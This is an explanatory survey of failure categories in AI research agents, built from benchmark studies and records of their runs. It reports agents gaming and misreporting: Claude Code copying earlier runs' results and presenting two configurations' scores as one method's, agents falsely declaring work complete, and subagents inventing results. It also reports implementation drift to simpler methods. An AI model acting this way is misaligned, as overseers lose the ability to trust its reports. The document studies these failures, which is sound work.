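# How AI agents fail at machine learning research: failure categories drawn from records of their runs

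## Research agents, records of their runs and failure categories

A research agent is a language model that plans, writes code, runs experiments and reports results over many steps without human help. Each run leaves a detailed record. To find out why a run failed, researchers read its record and assign the failure to a category, such as an invented result or a bug that the agent never fixed. Developers can use the number of failures in each category to decide what to repair. The usefulness of these counts depends on which stages of research the categories link failures to, and on whether a second reader of the same record would choose the same category.

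*Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) distinguishes agents from assistants, such as an ordinary chatbot, by who decides the sequence of steps. A person using an assistant decides the steps and asks for one piece of work at a time, whereas an agent chooses each step itself after seeing the result of the last.

### From a task to a report

An agent might be asked to raise the accuracy of an image classifier. It receives a written description of the task, a folder of labelled pictures and a starter script. It lists the files, reads the script and writes a short plan to measure the existing model and then try a deeper one. It runs the script and reads an accuracy of 62% in the output. It then edits the code, trains again, gets 71%, and writes a report that gives both figures.

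The language model produces only text. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives it tools, runs its commands and decides when a run ends. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a study from the evaluation organisation METR, used a very plain scaffold for most of its models. The model writes one command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, including any errors, and the loop repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a usage limit. The study used a more elaborate scaffold for OpenAI's o1. The model drafts a plan and proposes six commands, three that follow the plan and three that ignore it. It then scores each command twice on a scale from −2 to 2, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average score.

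The same model can behave quite differently in these two settings, so a failure reflects both the model and its scaffold. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a model plus a "harness", their word for the scaffold.

The full record of one run is its trajectory, which consists of the agent's text, its commands, the outputs and the files it made. MLAgentBench is an early benchmark for research agents. Its user guide, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *MLAgentBench*, lists the contents of one run's log folder: a main log of the research process, a trace of the interactions, saved states of the agent, snapshots of its working folder, the total time and, if the system broke down, an error file. The guide adds that users must also capture the terminal output to detect crashes from lack of memory. Fei and colleagues keep the generated code, the data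 and the final report alongside the log, so they can compare a number in the report with the file that should contain it. Their trajectories average 92 steps, so even one takes a while to read carefully.

### Four benchmarks

Much of the evidence about failures comes from four benchmarks, that is, fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring.

*MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024) contains 13 tasks, ranging from improving a model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, to recent research problems. The agent starts from working code, and a run succeeds if the final version beats that baseline by more than 10%.

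*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. The agent starts from scratch and has 24 hours and one graphics card to produce a file of predictions. The main score is the share of attempts that would have earned at least a bronze medal against the human entrants. The researchers also tested MLAgentBench's scaffold on these competitions, with its time limit set to 24 hours.

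*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks the agent to replicate 20 papers from a 2024 machine learning conference without looking at the original code. In the main experiment, the agent had at most 12 hours. A fresh machine then reruns the agent's code, and a model judge, a language model that grades in place of a person, checks the result against a weighted list of pass-or-fail requirements. There are 8,316 requirements across the 20 papers.

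RE-Bench consists of seven research engineering problems, each of which should take a human expert about eight hours. Kwa and colleagues describe one that involves making a training script faster and another that involves repairing a language model with scrambled embeddings (the numbers that represent words inside the model). Each problem has its own scoring function, such as the logarithm of the running time. Kwa and colleagues counted a run as a success if it reached the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

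The four benchmarks differ in how much an agent can find out about its own score, which matters for judging some failures. Starace and colleagues point out that the agent has access to the scoring function on most RE-Bench tasks. MLE-bench offers a tool that checks whether the file of predictions is valid but gives no score, and PaperBench hides its list of requirements from the agent. Quitting early would get the same label on RE-Bench and PaperBench, but an agent on RE-Bench could usually have checked how poorly it was doing, while one on PaperBench may have misjudged how much work was left. Most of the failure descriptions for these benchmarks also concern models from 2023 to early 2025, such as GPT-4 and o1, which today's agents far outperform.

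### Six recurring categories

A failure taxonomy is a set of categories for sorting failures. There is no standard taxonomy, and most studies define their own, but six categories recur under different names.

A *hallucinated result* is a reported number or finding that no run produced. The instructions to agents in *MLR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for open-ended research, forbid synthetic results and fake data. The category is narrower than overclaiming. If the agent above had reported its 71% and added that deeper networks always perform better, the claim would be too strong, but the 71% would still have come from a run.

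A *bad plan* would fail even if the agent carried it out perfectly. Kwa and colleagues include choosing tools that could not do the job. Their category does not cover an agent that departs from a good plan. That failure has its own category in *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of failed agent runs on tasks that include retail customer service and diagnosing incidents in cloud services.

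An *unrecovered bug* is an error in code or in a command that the agent has not fixed when the run ends. Kwa and colleagues count a similar failure, "repeating failed actions", in which the agent keeps issuing the same failing command. The two categories only partly overlap, because an agent that tries ten different repairs without success has an unrecovered bug but is not repeating itself.

A *timeout* occurs when an external time limit stops the agent's work. There can be one limit for each program the agent runs and another for the whole attempt. In MLE-bench's main setup, which used a Kaggle-specific scaffold called AIDE, a single program could run for up to nine hours and the whole attempt for up to 24. An agent that hits the shorter limit loses one experiment but can continue until the longer limit ends the attempt.

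*Resource exhaustion* means that a run is damaged or ends because it used up memory, disk, budget or context length (the amount of text the model can take in at once). Chan and colleagues saw several forms of it, including commands that overloaded the disk and files long enough to fill the context. Timeouts have a separate category because they are so common, although time is also a resource.

*Premature termination* is when an agent ends its own run with time left and the task unfinished. It can only happen if the scaffold lets the agent stop, as PaperBench's basic scaffold does. AIDE gives the model no way to stop and keeps prompting it for improvements until 24 hours have passed or it has produced 500 candidate solutions, so a count of zero under AIDE is not evidence of whether the model would have quit. A run can also end early because the operating system killed the process for using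 too much memory, and the length of the run is not enough to distinguish this from premature termination.

### Symptoms, causes and outcomes

Some of these categories describe symptoms, others causes, and others outcomes. A symptom, such as an error message, appears in the record while the run is still going. A cause is a factor that, if it had been different, would have let the run succeed. An outcome is the state the run or its report ended up in.

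Timeout, premature termination and a hallucinated result in a final report are normally outcomes, while "bad plan" is a claim about cause. Unrecovered bugs and resource exhaustion usually appear in the record as symptoms, because the log shows that a program crashed but not why. In a single run, a bad plan can lead to a crash, which then leads to an early stop. An annotator who has to pick one of these as the failure is choosing how far back to trace it.

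Barke and colleagues describe a run in which an automatic judge picked out the wrong failure. The agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a document and based its plan on that assumption. Human annotators labelled the run as invented information, but the judge chose a safety filter that blocked the agent much later, at step 51. The block was real, but it was downstream of the original mistake. Fei and colleagues record the stage at which a failure appears separately from its root cause, though identifying the root cause is still a matter of interpretation.

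### Three labelling rules

A label is a single failure category assigned to a run or to a step in it. The labelling rule determines how many labels a run gets and which event they describe.

The simplest way to label failures is to give each run one category. Kwa and colleagues did this for a sample of 63 failed runs, choosing from a short list of categories. The totals are easy to read because they add up to the number of runs. When several categories fit a run, though, the rule does not specify which one to choose.

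Another approach, used in Fei and colleagues' study, is for a judge to assign one label to each failure it detects, so a single trajectory may have a dozen or more labels. Every detected failure is recorded, but a minor slip counts the same as a fatal error.

The last rule labels only the critical step, the earliest error from which the run does not recover. Barke and colleagues' annotators first marked every point at which the agent failed to make progress toward a correct outcome, including mistakes it later corrected. They then picked out the critical step and assigned it one of nine categories. *AgentAtlas* (2026) uses the same nine categories, with minor name changes, and keeps the single label. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment banking work, uses a looser variant in which a language model finds the earliest step where the agent did something clearly wrong, whether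 or not the agent recovered.

### One run under each rule

A hypothetical run shows how much depends on the rule. The agent must again improve an image classifier within eight hours, using a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

| Minute | What happens | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The agent chooses a network that needs about 40 gigabytes | Bad plan |
| 5 | Training starts and crashes for lack of memory | Resource exhaustion |
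| 7–16 | The agent makes small edits and reruns the script four times, with the same crash each time | Unrecovered bug |
| 19 | It writes a report that gives an accuracy of 91%, although no training run has finished | Hallucinated result |
| 20 | It submits the report with seven hours and forty minutes left | Premature termination |

An annotator limited to one label per run would probably choose premature termination, because the agent gave up almost at once and Kwa and colleagues' definition of abandoning a task includes submitting a nonsensical or unchecked answer. Hallucinated result and unrecovered bug would also be defensible choices. Kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, is used to detect such disagreements.

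If the annotator labels every failure, the run yields five labels, one for each row. That is the total under Fei and colleagues' method, which counts a category at most once per run. Barke and colleagues mark each failing step in their first pass, so the five separate crashes would bring the total to eight.

Under the critical-step rule, the run's only label is bad plan, because the agent chose the oversized network at minute 2 and never reversed that choice. However, Barke and colleagues define the critical step both as the first "unrecoverable" failure and as the earliest one from which the agent "does not recover". The choice at minute 2 was recoverable, since a smaller network would have fitted, so an annotator who took "unrecoverable" literally might instead choose minute 20, when submitting the report ruled out any repair, and label the run premature termination. *BankerToolBench*'s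 variant also points to minute 2, but if the agent had mistyped a file name at minute 1 and corrected it straight away, the typing error might have been recorded as the failure for the whole run.

In a hundred runs exactly like this one, with the critical step at minute 2, premature termination would make up 100% of the labels under the one-label rule, 20% if annotators label every failure once per run, and 0% under the critical-step rule. Bad plans would make up 0%, 20% and 100%, respectively. Someone who saw only the one-label figures might remove the agent's option to stop, and could well get seven more hours of the same crash. If they saw only the critical-step figures, they might tell the agent how much memory it has, which would probably help but would not address its readiness to report an accuracy it never measured.

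## Failures noted by reading logs without counting them

Much of the early evidence about research agents, and some of the most recent, comes from researchers who read logs and described what went wrong without labelling each run. This can show that a failure happens and how it unfolds, but not how often it happens, because the researchers do not report how many logs were free of it. Without rates, there is no sound way to rank the failures. Researchers are probably also more likely to report striking failures than dull ones.

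### MLE-bench and PaperBench

In their main experiment in 2024, Chan and colleagues made about 4,800 attempts at MLE-bench's 75 Kaggle competitions. They ran GPT-4o in three scaffolds: AIDE, MLAgentBench's scaffold and OpenHands, a general-purpose one. They also ran o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B in AIDE. They devote only a few paragraphs to the transcripts and do not say how many they read.

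All the agents often failed to produce a valid file of predictions. They did not always use the validation tool, although their prompts encouraged it and they could run it as often as they liked. GPT-4o in AIDE submitted a file in 70.7% of attempts but a valid one in only 54.9%, and for o1-preview the figures were 98.4% and 82.8%. Skipping the check can explain at most the invalid submissions, which were about 16% of attempts for each model. It may explain far fewer, since an agent could also have run the check and failed to fix the error it reported.

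In MLAgentBench's scaffold and OpenHands, GPT-4o tended to end its runs early, sometimes within the first few minutes, although it was told to keep improving its score for the full 24 hours. In MLAgentBench's scaffold, it also often opened files thousands of lines long, which filled its context window. Agents in all three scaffolds ran commands that overloaded the disk or memory, even though each machine had 440 gigabytes of memory and about four terabytes of disk. The system then killed the process, and the run ended early.

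The agents also rarely mentioned how long their code would take to run. They may have considered run time without mentioning it, but the overloaded machines also suggest that they paid little attention to limits. So does a side experiment in which the researchers added a second graphics card and found no attempt to use it in the several logs they read.

Chan and colleagues modified each scaffold and fixed many of the most obvious failures before these runs, so their list describes the failures that remained. A failure missing from the list may have been common before the fixes.

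Starace and colleagues took a similar approach with PaperBench in 2025, inspecting "several" logs by hand from 360 runs (three runs of each of six models on each of 20 papers). The models were GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently finished early, with output stating either that the replication was complete or that they had met a problem they could not solve. Both are premature termination, but an agent that wrongly reports that it has finished needs a better way to check its work, while one that gives up needs help with the obstacle.

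None of the models planned well for the 12 hours available, and o3-mini frequently had trouble using its tools. The scripts that agents left to reproduce their results ran for an average of five and a half minutes out of an allowed 12 hours, which means few agents could have set up large experiments.

Starace and colleagues conclude that the models were good at writing multi-step plans but failed to carry them out. They also fault every model for not working out how to use limited time, which is a planning failure. Both can be true if the plans listed sensible steps but scheduled them poorly. Reading a handful of logs also cannot show whether a model is unable to carry out a long plan or stops because the scaffold lets it. The same team later removed the option to stop, which raised the scores of o1 and o3-mini, and they expected better scaffolds to improve results further.

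### ResearchGym

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) leaves more of the research to the agent than either of those benchmarks, which give it a well-defined target. It takes five papers that earned special recognition at major conferences in 2025 and removes each paper's new method from its code, but keeps the data, the scoring scripts and the older methods used for comparison. The agent has to invent its own method and beat the older ones. The topics include teaching a model new categories without making it forget old ones, matching images to text, and explaining a model's predictions about time series.

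GPT-5 attempted each task three times and had 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. It beat the strongest of the older methods in one of the 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. The researchers also ran variants of their own scaffold and two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex. They studied more than 35 trajectories in all. The few paragraphs on MLE-bench or PaperBench imply a much less thorough reading.

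They name seven failure modes:

| Failure mode | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Overconfidence in weak hypotheses | Built on a method without basic checks, such as reproducing an older result |
| Optimization and myopia | Tuned small settings when the results called for a larger change |
| Non-comparable experiments | Changed several things at once, or changed the evaluation, and so could not tell whether they were improving |
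| Impatience and premature convergence | Kept patching the first approach that ran |
| Poor time and resource management | Launched expensive runs before checking the code, or left no time for grading |
| Parallel experiment collapse | Lost track of what they had tried and what was still running |
| Context-length limits | Made wrong tool calls and invented details as the record of the run grew |

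The case studies are more informative than the names. In one run, Claude Code started a training job that crashed. The log file stopped growing at 12:57, and the agent checked it at least six times between 20:46 and 22:13 that evening, finding the same size and time stamp each time. It even wrote that the time stamp was stuck, but because memory use had risen, it decided that the output was probably held in a buffer and kept waiting. Someone labelling only the end of this run might have called it a timeout and missed that the agent had seen the evidence of the crash and explained it away.

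One agent started three training jobs in parallel, mistook their empty logs for a sign that they had failed, and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. Another tried to remove duplicate processes with a command that killed every Python program on the machine, including the agent itself. The researchers saw this only once, so it is not evidence that agents often end their own runs by accident.

They also found reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way the task's designer did not intend. Claude Code could not generate the data it needed for one task, so it searched the disk, found folders left by earlier runs and copied their precomputed results. This happened while the team was still setting up the benchmark, and they isolated the workspaces before the final runs. On the image and text task, Claude Code tested two configurations. One scored 79.0% at finding text for an image and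 0.1% at finding an image for text, and the other's scores were almost exactly the reverse. The agent reported the two high scores as if a single method had achieved both. Each score came from a real run, so neither was hallucinated in the narrow sense.

Garikaparthi and colleagues tested whether poor ideas or poor execution held the agents back. They gave GPT-5 a short description of the method they had removed, without code or settings. On the reinforcement learning task, the agent's plan described the method correctly, but the part of its program that should have generated extra training data never produced any. The agent scored 71, against 4,101 for the published method. On two other tasks, it implemented the suggested idea successfully but still scored below the older methods. The researchers conclude that execution is the bigger obstacle.

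The results with hints are mixed. On the task of splitting materials science text into units a model can process, the hinted run reached 83% of the published score and the best run without a hint reached 49%, so knowing what to try seems to have helped. But there were few hinted runs, and ordinary runs of the same task varied widely, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from not knowing what to try.

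Poor exploration is easier to see. In more than 20 runs on the task of learning new categories, every agent combined a small trainable add-on to the model with a penalty for changing important weights, though the agents gave this method various names. The instructions left the approach open and encouraged a literature search. The researchers suspect that the older methods in the starter code often led the agents toward a single approach. When the researchers gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, most scores stayed flat and the agents spent much of the extra time on retries.

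The one run that beat the older methods also beat the published solution on the time series task, scoring 0.589 against 0.463 on the main measure. According to its log, the agent tracked its results, made targeted changes and recovered from errors. The researchers contrast these habits with the other runs, and they may well explain the success. But the researchers presumably knew the score when they described the run, and good habits are easier to find in a run known to have succeeded.

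### From an idea to a finished paper

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, tried to automate research from idea to paper. Six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro generated ideas, formed hypotheses, planned experiments, evaluated outputs, decided on revisions and outlined the paper. Claude Code, with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the text. The researchers took four ideas through this process in six runs. Three ideas failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth led to a paper accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

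One of the six failure modes that Trehan and Chopra describe is bias toward training data, in which the agent falls back on familiar tools despite its instructions. When asked to search for the latest version of a software library, Claude Code skipped the search and installed an old version. When errors followed, it often attributed the errors to the library and went back to the version from its training data.

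Implementation drift means that the agent replaces a difficult method with a simpler one when it runs into trouble. In one case, the idea being tested combined a learned model of an environment with a planner that searches through possible futures. The training job hit time limits after completing only 1% of its steps, so Claude Code rewrote it around a standard method that left out the planner. Even if the new code ran without errors, it would not have tested the original idea, but someone who checked the log only for crashes would have counted the rewrite as a recovery.

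The agents also lost track of earlier decisions over long projects. For instance, they changed training settings that the plan had already fixed. Trehan and Chopra call this a memory and context problem. They use "overexcitement" to describe agents announcing success when the results had clearly failed. In an example from their summary of *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* on the forum LessWrong, an agent presented an average error of exactly zero as a validated hypothesis, when it was a sign that something had broken.

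The remaining two failure modes are insufficient domain intelligence and weak scientific taste. One agent tested a hypothesis even though its baseline model performed 95% below the established level, which made any comparison meaningless. Another planned to train on a fixed dataset with a method that has to collect new data as it learns. The two categories are hard to tell apart. The full report places the mistake about fixed data under taste, but a reader could just as easily call it a gap in knowledge of the field.

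Trehan and Chopra list two primary failure modes for each idea. Implementation drift is listed for all three ideas that failed, so it is a plausible cause. Bias toward training data is listed for two of the failed ideas. It is also listed, along with memory problems, for the idea that succeeded, so a run can show a named failure mode and still produce an accepted paper. In their LessWrong summary, the researchers attribute the success partly to the idea itself, which required collecting and analysing model responses without training a model. When something went wrong, the agents could fix it.

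People also influenced which runs counted as failures. The system had an agent for deciding when to revise an idea, but the researchers ended most of the failing experiments themselves before it was used. They also picked the ideas and toned down exaggerated claims in the drafts. They say they observed the failure modes without measuring them and cannot judge how frequent or important each one is. They suspect that overexcitement comes from training models to please people, but they cannot confirm this from their logs.

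### Shadow evaluations of two unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of engineering that worked but research that failed. It introduces "shadow evaluation", in which an agent receives the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, works on it without seeing the paper, and submits its own paper to the original authors for review. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

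The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. One was about whether researchers could split a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become unreliable because the data have changed. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, along with $3,000 of model use and credits for renting graphics cards.

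Four of the five runs used Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. The two pilots had reasoning switched off, and the two main runs used extra-high reasoning. The fifth run repeated the question about tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures.

In the main runs, the agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system folder was missing, the agent found the cause and fixed it. The only technical obstacle that required human help was a bug in OpenClaw. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but criticised the choice of data, the reasoning and the writing.

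Kirgis and colleagues trace the rejections to five failure modes. The agents had poor judgement about what makes research publishable. They tested their ideas on small hand-picked or artificial datasets, then treated weak negative results as findings. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

The agents also responded uncreatively to problems in the research design. An AI reviewer built into the setup never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but did not act on the most serious criticisms. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the AI reviewer may simply have rejected everything, since it never saw a good paper.

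The agents did not backtrack effectively either. The one working on tables ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining days arguing that no such detector could exist. The setup may have encouraged this, because it required a paper and gave the agent no way to report failure.

The fourth mode is poor resource awareness. Both main runs ended with more than half the model budget unspent, and one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. GPT-5.6 Sol, in contrast, spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. The category therefore includes both spending too little and spending too fast, and advice to use more of the budget would have made the second problem worse.

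The last mode is instruction drift, in which the agent stops following instructions as the run goes on. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and only one of the two agents used the paid review it had been told to get. The scaffold may have contributed, because the team's workaround for the OpenClaw bug reset the session 14 times in one run and five times in the other, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the two runs failed in similar ways despite the different number of resets.

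Readers of the same runs agreed that something had gone wrong but described it differently. Some co-authors attributed the failures to a lack of creativity, while others saw faulty reasoning or an agent locked into an early belief. The core team also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and that they may have more readily noticed failures that fitted their expectations.

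A survey taken before the runs offers a partial check on that bias. Ten of the 12 collaborators who answered expected the agents to take shortcuts, and the log readers found some. Nine of 11 expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve, but the readers reported that this had not happened. They also found no significant reward hacking. Subagents, to which the main agent delegated work, invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught every case before the final draft.

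Five runs on two questions is a small sample, and the team could not test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research. *NeuriCo*, an open-source research system presented at ICML 2026, provides some support. Its developers ran agents 180 times on more than 60 machine learning ideas over 20 weeks, and they also report that the agents executed experiments well but could not judge the quality of research. The larger sample makes it less likely that the failure is a fluke, but measuring how often it occurs would require labeling the runs, as Fei and colleagues did for 800 of theirs.

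### Better models, harder tasks or different readers

Between 2024 and 2026, the failures that researchers emphasised shifted from crashes and early stopping to poor judgement. Better models partly explain this shift. GPT-4o overloaded its machines in 2024, whereas Opus 4.8 repaired broken ones in 2026. The shadow evaluations also allow a rough comparison of Opus 4.8 with and without reasoning on the same two questions. Without reasoning, it skimmed the literature, wrote much worse papers and finished within a few days. With extra-high reasoning, it improved on all of these, but the five main failure modes remained. The team also revised the scaffold between the two sets of runs, so reasoning may not account for all of the improvement.

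The tasks changed as well. A Kaggle competition supplies the problem, the data and the measure of success, so an agent has little opportunity to choose a bad research question. Trehan and Chopra's results suggest that this matters a great deal. Their models were older than Opus 4.8 and still had many engineering problems, but they also showed poor scientific judgement. Weak judgement was evidently there before the engineering improved, and it became visible when agents got open-ended work.

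Every team found agents that handled time or computing power badly, but the teams classified this failure differently. It is the clearest example of how the readers influenced the way failures were described.

| Study | What the agent started from | How the readers described poor use of time or computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | A competition with data and a scoring rule | Failure to factor limits into the strategy |
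| Starace and colleagues | A published paper to replicate | Failure to plan for limited time |
| Garikaparthi and colleagues | Working code, older methods and a scoring script | Poor time and resource management |
| Trehan and Chopra | Two papers to combine into a new idea | Weak scientific taste, for a plan that could not run within six hours on one graphics card |
| Kirgis and colleagues | A research question | Poor resource awareness |

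One study classifies an infeasible plan as a resource problem and another as a problem of taste. Some of the apparent shift toward failures of judgement therefore comes from using different labels for the same kind of failure.

Agents also still stop early. Kirgis and colleagues point to a remark in the public results of another benchmark, PostTrainBench, that someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time was up. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, cites a study of ten models in Claude Code in which 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. Starace and colleagues saw much the same behaviour in 2025.

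The failures readers find also depend on what they check. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, compares papers by nine recent agents with the underlying code and records. Of 135 submissions, 90 had a mismatch between the paper and the code, and 68 contained false claims of completed work. Kirgis and colleagues also examined the code and found no such pattern in their runs, but they had instructed the main agent to double-check its helpers. Judgement may have been the main weakness left in that setup without being the main weakness of research agents in general.

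Most plausibly, better models removed many of the engineering failures, and open-ended tasks exposed problems of judgement that the earlier benchmarks were unlikely to reveal. How much each change contributed is unknown, because none of these teams had the same readers examine old and new models on the same tasks.

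## Counts of labelled failures in samples of runs

Some researchers label every run in a sample and count the labels. This gives a rate for each failure, so they can compare agents, which they could not do from a selective reading of logs. The rates depend on how the researchers drew the sample and on which denominator they used. Some studies report percentages of all runs, while others report percentages of failed runs or of individual wrong claims, so a failure can be common by one measure and rare by another.

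### One label per run

Huang, Vora and colleagues (2023) published an early count in *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents*, which presented the first version of MLAgentBench. They read the runs on one of the benchmark's 15 tasks, improving an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and sorted most of them into five groups.

| Group | What happened in the run |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The agent claimed knowledge it did not have or made up a result, such as a gain from code it never ran |
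| Debugging | The agent could not fix its own change to the code, mostly because of mismatched array shapes, wrong variable names or bad indentation |
| Token length | The prompt outgrew the model's context |
| Bad plan | The plan brought no direct progress, for instance because the agent dropped part of the data before checking whether it was useful |
| Success | The agent knowingly completed the task and declared a final answer |

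With Anthropic's Claude-1, 40% of runs got stuck in debugging and 20% involved hallucination. These are percentages of all runs, including successful ones, so debugging made up more than 40% of Claude-1's failures. GPT-4 avoided both problems and failed more often because of bad plans. People assigned the labels. The researchers had considered having GPT-3.5 check each run against a list of questions but judged a model's labels too unreliable.

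The samples were small. Each Claude-1 agent had 25 runs, so 40% is ten runs. Each GPT-4 agent had eight, and even if none of those runs involved hallucination, the true rate could be as high as about a third. The researchers also limited GPT-4 to 30 actions per run because of its cost, while Claude-1 had 50, so GPT-4 had less time to get stuck.

The debugging and bad-plan categories also overlap. Huang and colleagues describe the typical debugging failure as one in which the agent plans too complex an edit and then cannot make it work. Another reader could reasonably have labelled some of those runs as bad plans. The scaffold also contributed to these failures, since the version of the agent that kept a research log, a running summary of its earlier steps, tended to attempt bigger changes and get stuck on them. On CIFAR-10, Claude-1 without the log even outperformed GPT-4 with it.

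The hallucination group includes more than hallucinated results. In one example, the agent called an accuracy of 26.35% an improvement, although the baseline of 51.80% was listed just above. The lower figure may well have come from a real run, in which case only the comparison was false. The researchers also made the agent fill in a "fact check" entry at each step, because early versions often claimed gains from code they had not run. The 20% rate was measured with this safeguard in place.

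For the 2024 version of the benchmark, Huang and colleagues tested seven models and named long-term planning and reducing hallucination among the key challenges. Success rates ranged from 100% on well-established datasets to 0% on some recent Kaggle competitions. Because success rates vary so much, the mix of failures on CIFAR-10, one of the field's most familiar datasets, is a poor guide to the mix on harder tasks.

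There is some evidence that two of the categories, bad plans and hallucinations, apply more widely. In *AttackPilot*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2025) read traces of the MLAgentBench agent on a security task, testing whether a machine learning service leaks private information. They found four types of error: bad plans, inability to follow instructions, loss of the task's context, and hallucinations. But they were presenting their own agent as a remedy for these errors, so they had a reason to emphasise them.

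### Sixty-three failures by GPT-4 and o1

Kwa and colleagues took random samples of 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, then labelled each run by hand with exactly one category, using the same categories for both models. Their suite has 170 tasks: seven from RE-Bench, 97 longer software tasks and 66 single steps that take a person less than a minute. The published counts do not separate the RE-Bench runs, so they describe software agents in general more than research agents.

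Their categories include poor planning or tool choice, and repeating failed actions. Another, incorrect mental math or reasoning, covers a mistake in arithmetic or logic at a crucial step that makes the run fail. Premature task abandonment covers both agents that gave up and overconfident agents that submitted unchecked answers, often before looking at all the code or information they needed.

| Category | GPT-4, 31 failures | o1, 32 failures |
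|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or tool choice | 4 (13%) | 6 (19%) |
| Incorrect mental math or reasoning | 6 (19%) | 7 (22%) |
| Premature task abandonment | 8 (26%) | 16 (50%) |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 (39%) | 2 (6%) |
| Other | 1 (3%) | 1 (3%) |

Repetition almost disappeared, abandonment roughly doubled as a share of failures, and the rest barely changed.

A sample of 32 leaves a lot of room for chance. If *p* is the share in the sample, *n* the number of runs and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, a standard formula for small samples, the Wilson interval, gives the plausible range for the true share:

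(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 16 abandoned runs out of 32, *p* is 0.5 and the result is 0.5 ± 0.164, so abandonment could account for anywhere from about 34% to 66% of o1's failures. Halving the width of that range would take about 140 labelled failures.

The other intervals are similarly wide. For GPT-4, abandonment could be anywhere from 14% to 43% of failures, which overlaps with o1's range. The ranges for repeated actions, 24% to 56% for GPT-4 and 2% to 20% for o1, don't overlap. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small tables of counts, a difference this large in repeated actions would arise about one time in 400 if the two agents really repeated failed actions equally often. The difference in abandonment would arise about one time in 14 if their rates were equal, which is weak evidence of a real difference, especially with several categories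 to compare.

Even these ranges are probably too narrow. The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but each agent attempted each task about eight times, and failures on the same task are likely to be similar. The formula also assumes that every label is correct.

Abandonment's share rose partly because the shares must add up to 100%, so when the share of repeated actions fell, the other categories had to make up more of the total. Without the repeated actions, abandonment accounts for 8 of GPT-4's 19 remaining failures (42%) and 16 of o1's 30 (53%), a much smaller gap than when they are included. The table also doesn't show how often each agent failed. GPT-4 would have had to fail nearly twice as often as o1 to have abandoned more tasks per attempt.

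Kwa and colleagues offer two other explanations for the increase. Because o1 solved more tasks, its failures came from harder ones, which agents may abandon more readily. The increase could also be a quirk of o1.

The two models also ran in different scaffolds, which could affect the drop in repetition. GPT-4 used the plain scaffold, while o1 used the one that proposes six commands at each step, because o1 seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback. A scaffold that always offers alternatives should make it harder to repeat the same failing command.

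Other evidence suggests that the models themselves improved. Contractors read every run by every model on five groups of tasks, including training machine learning models and breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems. Early models often got stuck in loops after trivial mistakes, while models from GPT-4o onward recovered more often. GPT-4o ran in the same plain scaffold as GPT-4, so the scaffold cannot explain that improvement. But the researchers chose those five groups because newer models did much better on them, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

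A sample of failed runs also leaves out any run that passed by reward hacking. If an agent reached the required score on a RE-Bench task this way, its run counted as a success.

### Labels by stage of research

Other studies classify failures by the stage at which they arose. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this for *FIRE-Bench*, in which agents try to rediscover published findings about language models. The agent receives a research question, the datasets and the measure to use, but not the original method or conclusion. One question, for example, is how a model's accuracy depends on the position of the relevant document in a long input. The published answer is that accuracy is highest when the document is at the start or end and lowest when it is in the middle.

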